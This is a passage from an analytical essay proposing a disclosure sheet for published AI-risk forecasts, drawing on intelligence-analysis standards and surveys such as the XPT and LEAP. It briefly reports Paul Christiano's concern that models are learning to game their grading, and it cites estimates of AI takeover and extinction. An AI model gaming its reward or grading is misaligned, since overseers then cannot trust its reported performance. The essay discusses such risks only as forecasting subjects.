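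Forecasters can also state the probability that they will substantially revise a small estimate. Suppose a panel gives 0.38% now and thinks there is a 3% chance that by 2030 it will have raised its estimate to 10%. That possibility contributes 0.03 × 10% = 0.3% to today's estimate, so in the other 97% of cases its later estimate must average (0.38 − 0.3)/0.97 ≈ 0.08%. Most of the 0.38% therefore comes from the chance of one large upward revision. Another panel could publish the same number but expect its estimate to stay near 0.38% whatever happens.

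Levin (2025), in *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, doubts that analysts should start from probabilities when making qualitative judgments. Levin imagines a man who has gone to 4 of the last 17 parties he was invited to. This record suggests a 24% chance that he will go to the next one, but the figure changes with each added detail, such as who the host is or whether it is raining. If a colleague invites him on a road trip, which has never happened before, there is no record to calculate a probability from. Levin proposes that analysts map out the argument for a judgment, rate how certain it makes them, and then translate that rating into the usual terms for the reader.

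Extinction from AI is a road trip and not a party, so the criticism applies. A published map of the argument would also be useful because it would show which step the experts and superforecasters dispute, but it can't replace the probability. A government deciding how much to spend on a precaution has to weigh the danger against other dangers, and if forecasters won't supply a number, an official with less time will make one up.

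### Assumptions and warning signs

Directive 203 uses the word "linchpin" for an assumption that holds an argument together. Analysts must state such assumptions and explain what would follow if they proved wrong. For AI risk, the obvious linchpin is the date when AI matches human abilities, because a later date leaves less of the century in which the harm could occur.

The XPT's follow-up survey gives a rough idea of how much the forecasts change if that assumption fails. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6% when the question assumed human-level AI by 2070, though part of the rise comes from that question's looser wording. Even so, 0.225% is the wrong figure to take from the superforecasters for a reader who thinks early human-level AI is likely. The assumption doesn't explain the whole gap between the two groups, because the experts' median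 was still six times the superforecasters' when both assumed human-level AI by 2070.

Indicators are events that would change the forecast, and they impose a discipline that publishers may not expect. Suppose a panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. It names a warning sign that it thinks is 20% likely by 2030 and that would raise its estimate to 10%. If x is its estimate when 2030 passes without the sign, then

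0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × x = 3%, so x = 1.25%

The panel has committed to cutting its estimate by more than half if nothing happens. It is inconsistent to list alarming signs that would raise an estimate without also lowering it when they fail to appear. Optimists are inconsistent in the same way if they list the successes that would reassure them but never say how a failure would change their estimate.

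Good indicators may be scarce. The best one from the adversarial collaboration was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides. That result is worth publishing too, because a reader who knows that no event before 2030 is likely to settle the matter won't put off a decision to wait for one.

### Whether anyone scores the outcomes

Directive 203 calls for analysts to make accurate judgments and write clearly enough for others to check them, but it doesn't require anyone to score intelligence forecasts against what happened. The reviews it sets up examine whether a report followed the standards, and the metrics in the Senate bill would measure the same thing, so an analyst whose forecasts were all wrong could still pass.

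Reviewers using the official rating scale score a report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on eight of the nine standards for analysts' methods. For the ninth, accuracy, they choose "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", none of which has a numerical score. Tim van Gelder, who worked on a research project that tested the scale, points out that adding up the scores would leave out accuracy, the standard that matters most. It would also give charts the same weight as logic, so a report with glaring reasoning errors could still score well.

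His group found that single reviewers agreed poorly with one another, and that reasonable agreement required combining three reviewers' ratings. Some reviewers said the scale encouraged box-ticking, because they looked for a paragraph about assumptions without asking whether it named the right ones. A disclosure sheet for AI forecasts has the same weakness. Van Gelder suggests starting from full marks and looking for specific faults instead, which is quicker and probably better for someone who only has to decide whether to rely on a forecast. That reader could stop at a missing resolution rule or an unexplained change of panel.

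Outsiders have done some of the scoring that the directive leaves out. In a 2014 paper, David Mandel and Alan Barnes analysed 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and their probabilities were well calibrated. Their main fault was hedging more than their record justified, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards removed much of the error. Scoring the forecasts made this correction possible, and AI forecasters who underestimated progress could make the same kind.

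Forecasts are much harder to score when reports state them only in words. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared US intelligence reports with an internal prediction market and concluded that the market was more accurate. Five analysts had read the reports for the study and inferred the probabilities they implied. Mandel replied that the inferred figures closely tracked the readers' own opinions, and that the readers' personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market. It is therefore unclear whether the study measured the accuracy of the reports or of their readers. Any AI forecast that says "plausible" or "a real risk" is open to the same dispute years later.

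Following the standards seems to be linked to somewhat greater accuracy. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, studied assessments that Dutch military analysts wrote during their qualification training. More rigorous assessments were more often correct, though rigor had a weaker link with how precise the probabilities were. Assessments that put the odds at 50–50 were less rigorous and less useful to readers. The analysts were trainees, and careful people may simply be better at both following standards and forecasting, so the study supports asking for disclosure but doesn't show that disclosure improves a forecast.

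Without scores, a dispute about quality can become a dispute about who gets to judge. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports, identified by a presidential advisory board, for falling short of the standards and for political bias. *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, objected that political appointees had made a judgment that belongs to intelligence professionals. Joey Stabile of American University examined one of the withdrawn assessments, on women in white supremacist violence, and thought its analysis strong. An outsider can't settle this from the standards alone, because both sides appeal to them. A record of which forecasts came true would at least give both sides other evidence to use.

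### Dating, revising and retiring a forecast

The front of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) states that it used information available as of March 14, 2026, and that it mainly concerns the following year. Few AI forecasts provide both facts, though they take only a couple of lines. The National Intelligence University's paper shows why the first is needed. ODNI released it in June 2024, but its information cutoff is April 30, 2019, so anyone who went by the release date would think its account of the agencies' habits was five years more current than it is.

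A survey has no single cutoff, because its panelists answer on different days. LEAP's eighth survey, which FRI published in June 2026, was still open when METR's result for Mythos came out on May 8. Panelists who forecast software task lengths before then couldn't have seen the result, but those who answered in the last four days could have. The median of 3.4 hours combines both groups' answers. FRI has the time of each answer, so it could publish separate medians for answers given before and after May 8, unless too few people answered late for the second median to be informative.

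Publishers should also say when a forecast stops being usable. A fixed date works for slow-moving subjects, but AI benchmark results can pass a forecast within weeks. One simple rule is that a forecast of a rising quantity expires when the quantity comes within 10% of the forecast value. METR's figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes is 9% short of the 3.4 hours forecast for December, so that forecast would have expired on May 8, three days before the survey closed and some weeks before anyone outside FRI could read it. An expired forecast should no longer be used in decisions, but FRI should still score it in December, since dropping expired forecasts would remove the worst misses from the record.

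When a major judgment is revised, the directive requires analysts to say that it has changed and what new information or reasoning changed it, without boilerplate. The UK's Common Analytical Standards (PHIA, 2025) add that analysts should keep a fully referenced copy for audit, and that a judgment should contain a hypothesis, a probability and a timeframe. Readers can then compare two versions of a judgment and see which of the three changed.

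LEAP's eighth survey only partly explains why its experts' average forecast of how much AI will matter by 2040 rose by 0.2 levels. FRI compared only people who had answered both times, so the rise can't come from a change in the panel. Perhaps one in five experts moved up a level and everyone else stayed put, or perhaps many moved in both directions and nearly canceled out. Panelists already write reasons for their forecasts, so FRI could count how many moved each way and ask them what changed their minds.

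Revisions to model-based forecasts need a different explanation, because forecasters can change the model as well as the data. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The year in the title was its authors' single most likely year for the events described. Their median dates were somewhat later, which many readers missed. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did. It attributed most of the shift to a change in its assumptions about how much AI would speed up AI research before that point.

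The forecasters moved their date later mainly because they changed how they calculate it, and they said so, as Directive 203 asks. A headline saying that they had "pushed back" the date would have suggested that AI progress had slowed. They could separate the effect of the new method from that of the new data by also running the old model on the new data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model gave 2028, the same model with a year of new data gives 2027, and the new model with that data gives 2031. The new data moved the forecast one year earlier, and the change of method moved it four years later. A reader who trusts the old model more than the new one should update toward an earlier date, even though the published forecast moved later.

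For the software-task forecast, an entry on dates and revisions could be this short:

> Panelists answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and those who answered before May 8 had not seen METR's result for Mythos. The forecast is for the end of 2026. It was meant to be used only until METR reported a model above 3 hours and 4 minutes, which happened on May 8. We will still score the original figure.

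## A disclosure sheet filled in for published AI forecasts, and how far to update

Publishers need the disclosure sheet in three lengths: one line for the headline, about half a page for the summary, and an appendix with everything else. The XPT report put its findings and supporting detail into one 754-page PDF, and a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether there was a handier version.

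The one-line version should give the event, the deadline, who answered and when. For the XPT it could read:

> 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 (median of 29 AI experts, 2022; 88 superforecasters said 0.38%)

Readers need the superforecasters' figure to see that the 3% is one side of a dispute, even though an editor short of space would cut that figure first.

The half-page version has twelve fields:

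| Field | What to enter | If it is missing, suspect that |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Exact wording, any condition, deadline, who decides | The headline describes a different event |
| Panel | How many answered, how many the organizers approached, and how | The panel is whoever was easy to reach |
| Independence | Shared reading, discussion, other forecasts seen | Many answers are really one opinion |
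| Interests | Employers, shares, grants, the project's funder | Someone with a stake in the answer produced it |
| Evidence | Direct, indirect or judgment | It is all judgment |
| Time | Median minutes on this question | People spent a few minutes |
| Incentive | Payment and scoring rule for this question | Nobody lost anything by guessing |
| Track record | Whose, on what, how many resolved, which baseline | There is none, or it is poor |
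| Spread | Percentiles, averaging rule, answer format | The panel is badly split |
| Confidence | How well founded the figure is, and its main assumption | It depends on something many readers would reject |
| Dates | When people answered, when the forecast expires | Events have overtaken it |
| Revisions | Earlier figures, and why they changed | The number moved because the method did |

A blank field is more suspicious when it would have been easy to fill. Every publisher knows how many people answered and on what dates, so there is little excuse for omitting either. A track record takes years to build, so a new team that writes "none yet" has done nothing wrong.

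The appendix contains the full questionnaire and background text, the weighting, the anonymous answers with the panelists' reasons, and every earlier version. It also includes detail that an average hides. LEAP's experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by only 0.2 levels between the first and eighth surveys, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of participants moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level.

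The short, medium and long versions have to agree. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to a blog post that summarized LEAP's fifth survey and called superforecasters the most bullish group on automated forecasting. It argued that the findings in the full report were very different.

### Four forecasts on the sheet

Two of the forecasts below come from panels and two from individuals. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to get AI systems to behave as people intend. His personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10%, according to the Center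 for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

| Field | XPT: extinction from AI by 2100 | LEAP: AI and a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Christiano: AI takeover by late 2029 | Hubinger: extinction by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 3% | 60% | "High risk" | Above 10% |
| Question | AI cuts humanity below 5,000 people; no "no" until 2100 | AI solves one or substantially helps; FRI decides, with five mathematicians | Definition of "takeover" unknown | Definition unknown |
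| Panel | 29 AI experts, from an open call | 277 experts; about 8% of those approached had joined the project | One person | One person |
| Independence | Team discussion; shared list of earlier estimates | Answered separately; shared background text | Unknown | Unknown |
| Interests | 42% of all XPT experts had been to an Effective Altruism meetup; finances unknown | 28% tied to Effective Altruism and 8% at top AI labs, before weighting; Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls funded it | Unknown | Works for Anthropic; shares unknown |
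| Evidence | Judgment | Indirect: test scores, a company's statement | Judgment, with a reason | Judgment |
| Time | Dozens of hours on the tournament; on this question, unknown | Median 44 minutes for the whole survey | Unknown | Unknown |
| Incentive | None for this figure | Flat fee and accuracy prizes; number of prizes unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Track record | None at this range; 38 short-range questions | None when published | Unknown | Unknown |
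| Spread | Median; 95% interval 0.49% to 10% | Median; middle half 30% to 81% | No number | Lower bound only |
| Confidence | Rating unknown; 6% in a looser question assuming human-level AI by 2070 | Rating unknown | Rating unknown | Rating unknown; judges current models low-risk |
| Dates | Final answers October 31, 2022 | August 18 to September 15, 2025; overtaken November 2026 | November 2026 | September 2026 |
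| Revisions | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

"Unknown" in the last two columns means the reported statement didn't include that detail. Christiano may have given several of these details in the lecture.

Even the well-documented XPT looks weaker once the fields are filled in. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, explained that the report's main long-run figures are beliefs that forecasters were not paid to get right. They were paid for predicting other people's answers. Karger also described an experiment that split 1,500 members of the public into three groups. The group with no incentive did worst. The groups paid for accuracy and for predicting superforecasters' answers did better, and about equally well. The experiment used short-run questions, so it gives only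 a hint that the XPT's headline figures, which include forecasts for 2100, came from the weakest of the three arrangements.

The independence field records that the XPT's briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. One reader suspected that the experts had stayed close to that number. A participant who had put extinction at 22% suspected that others had treated a 10% estimate in the materials as the most pessimistic respectable view. The list can't have determined everyone's answer, because the superforecasters had the same materials and finished at 0.38%. But it is a reason to count the 29 answers as fewer than 29 independent opinions.

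The "dozens of hours" figure comes from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, and participants spread those hours over dozens of questions.

For LEAP's 60%, the dates are the most important entries on the sheet. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, in which AI agents reached a solution about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them. Whether that result or the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles LEAP's question, a 2025 estimate of the chance of such a result by 2040 is no longer useful to a reader in December 2026.

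### What one expert's statement is worth

Insiders sometimes know things that a panel doesn't, so it would be a mistake to throw out both personal statements just because few of their fields are filled.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and LEAP coauthor, explains his forecast on the Millennium question. A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced him most. Hassabis said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland considered whether this was hype or a serious estimate, gave it a good deal of credit, and put the chance by 2030 at 40%, compared with the experts' median of 20.4%. OpenAI solved one first, in September 2026, but Hassabis had the timing nearly right. This is a single success chosen in hindsight,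 and a laboratory head can foresee a mathematical result much more easily than an AI takeover.

The reasons given for a forecast can be more useful than the estimate itself. Christiano worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A reader can look for evidence of this without trusting Christiano's judgment about where it leads.

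Hubinger's job is harder to interpret. When an employee warns that the industry may kill everyone, the warning is more credible because it is awkward for the employer. But it can also advertise how powerful the products are, and it makes the speaker's research look more important. The sheet can only list the job, and readers have to decide whether it makes the warning more or less credible.

The strongest reason for caution is that reporters choose which experts to quote. Suppose there are 200 comparable researchers, and 5% of them would call the danger high even if it were small. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, which is over 99.99%. A reader would hear such a warning either way, so hearing one is almost no evidence. The share of researchers who would call the danger high is informative, but only a panel can measure it. Selection matters much less if the reader decided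 whose opinion to follow before learning what it was. The most useful missing field for such a reader is revisions, because a change in one person's estimate can't come from a reporter picking a different person.

Armstrong and Green (2017) are harsher, concluding in *Forecasting Methods and Principles* that expertise alone has no apparent value for forecasting complex situations in which causes are poorly understood and experts get little feedback on their predictions. AI takeover and extinction by 2100 both fit that description, so on this argument readers would have to discard the XPT's 3% along with the personal statements. Armstrong and Green recommend structured methods such as comparing analogous events, but most of the disagreement about AI takeover is over which analogy to use.

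### Working out an update

Suppose a reader thinks some AI disaster is 1% likely and meets a forecast of 20%. A convenient way to combine them uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds at 1% are 1/99, so the log-odds are −4.595. At 20% the odds are 1/4 and the log-odds −1.386. If the reader gives the forecast a weight w between 0 and 1,

new log-odds = (1 − w) × own log-odds + w × forecast's log-odds

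With w = 0.1, the log-odds are 0.9 × (−4.595) + 0.1 × (−1.386) = −4.274. The odds are e^(−4.274) ≈ 0.0139, a probability of about 1.4%. With w = 0.5, the log-odds are −2.991 and the probability is about 4.8%.

| Weight on the 20% forecast | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 4.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary weighted average | 1% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 15.3% | 20% |

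With an ordinary average, a source the reader hardly trusts can nearly triple the estimate. Averaging log-odds, like taking the geometric mean of odds, has the opposite fault. A reader who starts at one in a million and gives the 20% forecast half the weight ends at only 0.05%, so a starting figure that small needs a good reason.

The weight has a rough interpretation. Treat the reader's figure and the forecast as two imperfect measurements of what a fully informed person would say, with independent errors. If the forecast's typical error, in log-odds, is k times the reader's, the best weight is

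w = 1/(1 + k²)

The weight is 0.5 when k = 1 and 0.1 when k = 3, so a reader who gives a forecast a weight of 0.1 is treating it as three times as error-prone as their own figure. That is a bold position for someone who has thought about AI risk for ten minutes when the forecasters spent dozens of hours on it. Readers should also fill in the sheet for their own 1% estimate.

Shared errors reduce the weight further. If the two errors have correlation r, the formula becomes

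w = (1 − rk)/(1 + k² − 2rk)

With k = 2, the weight is 0.2 if there is no correlation and zero if r = 0.5, so a forecaster who is less reliable than the reader and has read the same articles may add nothing.

Nobody knows k or r for a forecast about 2100, so readers can't calculate the weight from the formulas. But the formulas show what a reader is claiming about k and r by choosing a weight.

### How the fields move the weight

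Here is how one reader, starting at 1%, might respond to an invented headline, "Experts see 20% chance of AI catastrophe by 2040", as the rest of the sheet arrives:

| What the reader learns | Weight | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the headline | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| The question covers the event the reader cares about | 0.10 | 1.4% |
| 40 of the 60 people approached took part | 0.20 | 1.9% |
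| The median panelist spent three hours on the question | 0.25 | 2.2% |
| The panel beat a "no change" baseline on 60 questions due within two years | 0.35 | 3.0% |
| The briefing told every panelist that an earlier panel had said 20% | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Answers ranged from 0.1% to 90% | 0.15 | 1.6% |

Another sensible reader might think the briefing harmless and the range unsurprising, and stop at 0.35 and 3.0%. The two readers agree on every fact in the table. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 1%, both readers would take it. If the threshold is 2%, only the second would, and they know that the briefing is what they should be arguing about.

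A mismatched question or an expired date can reduce a forecast's weight to zero, whatever else is on the sheet. A track record can raise the weight a lot for next year's benchmark scores but only slightly for 2100, since the XPT's short-run accuracy had no relation to its participants' views on long-run risk. Time spent matters most at the low end. Going from two minutes to an hour adds a good deal of weight, but the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration held about the same views after 80 hours as when they started.

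A missing number in a forecast matters less when the reader gives the forecast less weight. For a reader at 1% who gives Christiano's statement a weight of 0.2, the new estimate is 1.4% if "high risk" means 5% and 2.5% if it means 50%. At a weight of 0.5, the same two readings give 2.3% and 9.1%.

Leaving out a rival forecast misleads readers more. A reader who starts at 1%, sees only the XPT experts' 3% and gives it a weight of 0.3 moves up to 1.4%. A reader who starts at 1% but sees only the superforecasters' 0.38%, and gives it the same weight, moves down to 0.75%. A reader who sees both and gives each a weight of 0.3 stays at about 1%.

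### The XPT against Samotsvety

Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong competition record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. The XPT's 88 superforecasters put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity at 2.13%. After the Forecasting Research Institute posted the XPT's results on a forum, a reader there asked how much weight Samotsvety's other AI forecasts should get.

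A reply favored the XPT for its larger sample and for paying people to predict one another's answers, since those who did that best gave the lowest risk estimates. In Samotsvety's favor, the writer guessed that its members had spent longer thinking about the question and had deeper technical knowledge. A published disclosure sheet with fields for time and panel would have replaced those guesses with facts.

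The larger sample adds less information than its size suggests. If panelists' errors correlate at 0.3, 88 people are equivalent to 3.2 independent forecasters and 13 people to 2.8. The superforecasters' advantage in predicting others is even weaker evidence. The institute noted that it came from predicting other superforecasters, which may only show that they are a small community whose members talk to each other a lot.

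There is also some evidence for Samotsvety. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement looked at the few forecasters whom the blogger Scott Alexander had singled out for doing well in repeated contests. Two of them, Samotsvety and the combined Metaculus forecast, gave higher AI risks than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that people already worried about AI are more likely to notice such a pattern.

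The reply also warned that the two questions were hard to compare. A takeover needn't kill anyone, and AI could kill a tenth of humanity without taking over. Samotsvety's forecast also assumed that no catastrophe would come before AI was capable of planning a takeover. If we ignore that condition, both figures can be right only if fewer than 2.13/25 ≈ 9% of takeovers would kill more than a tenth of humanity. Most people who fear a takeover presumably think the share is higher, so the wording probably explains only part of the gap.

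A reader who treats the questions as roughly the same and trusts the groups equally arrives at about 8%. Trusting the XPT three times as much gives 4%, and trusting Samotsvety three times as much gives 14%. Equal trust seems about right given what was established in the thread, because the XPT's advantages mostly look smaller when examined and Samotsvety's were partly guesses.

### Objections to disclosure

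A small team can probably fill in the basic fields in an hour. METR (2025) reported in one sentence that its pilot survey on faster AI progress covered 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, which is enough for the panel field. The organizers of any survey also know its dates, wording, payment and averaging rule. Comparing respondents with the people who declined, or scoring a track record, takes much more work, and a small team can write "not measured" in those fields. How much to disclose should depend on how the forecast will be used. One line is enough for a forum post, but a forecast that a regulator will act on needs the appendix.

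Panelists may want to stay anonymous, especially if they work at AI companies. The sheet needs counts rather than names, so "8% work at top AI labs" is enough. Anonymity may even improve the forecasts. Armstrong and Green point out that people who bet anonymously in prediction markets face no penalty for contradicting what they have said in public. Written reasons are harder to disguise than numbers, because colleagues may recognize a panelist's favorite argument, but publishers can paraphrase them. Publishers should still include the interests field, because anonymity makes it the most necessary one.

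A full form can also give false assurance. Nearly every field can be filled in for the XPT, and "dozens of hours" looks impressive. Yet participants recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, and one who forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were incredibly good and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. A few silly answers have little effect on a median, but readers can't detect them from the reported hours. Organizers should report how many answers contradicted one another and what they did about them.

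Outside reviewers can find problems that a disclosure form misses. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, reviewed the XPT report. Its AI-assisted comparison of versions suggested that the published article left out several of the larger changes the reviewers had requested, such as more statistical tests. Readers can look up those requests and judge whether they matter.

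Publishers will also game the fields. They can pay for a large panel of people who know little, choose the baseline that makes them look best, or commission ten forecasts and release the one with the best sheet. Fixing the entries' definitions before collecting answers prevents some of this, and a field for forecasts commissioned but never published would expose selective release. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test the influential models used to forecast AI progress as adversarially as people test climate models and economic projections. The same institutions could check a random sample of disclosure sheets against the raw data. Even a gamed sheet is better than a forecast published without one, because outsiders can catch a false entry.

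The strongest objection comes from *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, a 2024 essay by a founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch. It argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their probabilities, and that most of this value is lost. FutureSearch sells forecasts built around reasons, so the founder has a commercial interest in the argument, but the essay's account of the incentives is convincing. Tournaments need at least 30 questions to identify the best forecasters, which leaves little time for each question. The founder spent half a day on one US Supreme Court case and was still improving the forecast. Participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk averaged 55 hours over 38 questions, or under an hour and a half per question.

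The essay proposes citing primary sources for key facts, having opponents write a joint account of the arguments, and building models whose parts a reader can change. Scott Alexander ran a series of eight such joint accounts on other topics, and four pairs of opponents reached a shared conclusion. A reader who rejects only one step of a model can replace it and see how the answer changes, which isn't possible with a median.

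A commenter replied that reasons take a lot of work to produce and that bare numbers have uses. People rely on weather forecasts without understanding them, and a number can show that opinion has shifted or that two people disagree, so they know where talking would help. The commenter also worried that if publishers responded to the demand for reasons with AI-written text, skeptics would just complain about hallucinations instead of made-up numbers.

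Both are right, but for different horizons. A scored record can stand in for reasons when a question resolves within a year or two. Even at that range, Metaculus has done worse on AI questions, where the essay reports a Brier score of 0.182, against 0.11 across all topics, though AI questions may simply be less predictable. Nothing can stand in for reasons in a forecast of extinction by 2100, so the sheet has fields for evidence and for the main assumption, and the full reasons belong in the appendix.

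More written reasoning isn't the solution. Murphy and colleagues report that they had to analyze and summarize 1.7 million words of reasons from LEAP's participants for the first three surveys. The average expert's explanation was 92 words long.

### Whether readers would use it

The evidence here is thin. Karger thinks policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who explain what drives an outcome. The FutureSearch essay cites a journal article that found decision-makers had little interest in probabilities at all. If that more basic obstacle is the main problem, better metadata won't solve it.

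Forecasters have been slow to adopt checklists either way. Researchers have distilled the field's findings into 139 principles, and Armstrong and Green report that the typical forecasting textbook mentioned 19% of them. One explanation they give is that nobody asks practitioners to use evidence-based methods. They advise clients to ask forecasters which methods they will use and why, and to find someone else if the reasons are poor. People can learn to apply a long checklist. Raters whom Armstrong hired online agreed closely when they scored advertisements against 195 items. But judging an argument is harder, as the low agreement among reviewers of intelligence reports suggests.

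The best sign that some readers want this information is the discussion under the XPT announcement. Readers asked how the organizers had defined an expert, worked out what the dropout rates implied, and argued over whether asking for odds would have shrunk the experts' estimates as it had the public's. But one reader took the narrow confidence interval around a median as a sign that the forecasters were sure of themselves, until another commenter explained the difference. Someone else misread a standard deviation because the report hadn't labeled it as percentage points. These readers were volunteers with a strong interest in the subject, and a minister's staff would probably read less and make more mistakes.

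Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiments showed that national security professionals respond to separate statements about evidence, disagreement and likely revisions. None of this work compares readers who saw an AI forecast alone with readers who saw it with a sheet. The Forecasting Research Institute could run that test cheaply on its public panel. One group would see "AI experts see a 3% chance of extinction", and a second would see the same figure with the twelve fields. Everyone would give their own estimate before and after. A third group could get a sheet describing a careless forecast. If that group's estimates moved as far as the second group's, readers would be responding to the presence of a sheet and ignoring its contents.
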